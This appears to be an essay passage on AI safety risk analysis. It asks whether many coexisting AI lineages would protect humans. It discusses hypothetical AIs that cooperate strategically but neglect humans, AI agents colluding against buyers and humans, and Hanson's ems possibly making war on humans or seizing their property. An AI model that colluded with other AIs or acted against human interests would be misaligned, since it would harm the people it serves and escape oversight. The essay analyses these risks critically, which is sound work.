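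On LessWrong, where the talk appeared as *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a reader objected that strategic cooperation isn't real friendship. A capable AI could work out when to help others, or when to explore, without valuing friendship or curiosity for their own sake. This is a serious problem for humans. AIs that cooperate only when it benefits them could have excellent relations with each other and still neglect us, because they would have no reason to help people who have nothing to offer.

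### What coexistence leaves out

Lineages can coexist stably with very unequal shares. If one of two lineages has 99 percent of running instances and the other recovers whenever it falls below 1 percent, the effective number of lineages is about 1.02. The larger lineage's owner could still dominate the smaller lineage's owner.

Ecological growth rates also don't account for the use of force. A lineage that grows reliably when rare could still lose all its data centers to an attack in one day. Its weights might survive somewhere, but the lineage's owner would have lost much of its power.

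Competitors can also collude. If ten owners with equal shares agree on prices and divide up the customers, the effective number of owners is still 10, but buyers face something close to a monopoly. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* points to economists' work on AI agents that collude in this way. AIs that communicate and cooperate better than humans might be better at colluding against us.

Laws can restrain force and collusion, but they have to cover both AIs and humans. Salib and Goldstein warn in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs with goals humans don't share will compete strategically with us, as rival nations do, and that existing legal institutions are not ready for this.

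In Hanson's world, ownership alone may not be enough to protect humans. As Econlib (2016) points out, ems vastly outnumber humans, while humans hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Ems also live much faster, and at 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 em generations pass in one human generation. If each had a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war with humans, the chance of war in that time would be 63 percent. Hanson's *Introduction* suggests that the institutions that keep peace among the strong could also protect the weak. That might work if ems couldn't take human property without endangering their own, but not if they could easily write separate rules for humans.

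Before the survival of many lineages could justify optimism about AI risk, several other things would have to be true:

- Many independent owners control the lineages, and none of them could defeat the rest together.
- The lineages have different weaknesses, and their owners can prepare defenses before an attack arrives.
- Enough of the AIs value human welfare, and customers or laws reward them for acting on it.
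- Courts or other institutions can punish violence and collusion, including when humans are the victims.

Stable coexistence could help such a balance last, because lineages that lost share would tend to recover. But it would also protect harmful lineages. If criminals kept using a dangerous open-weight lineage because it suited their work, reducing its share would not eliminate it, because it would grow again whenever it became rare.
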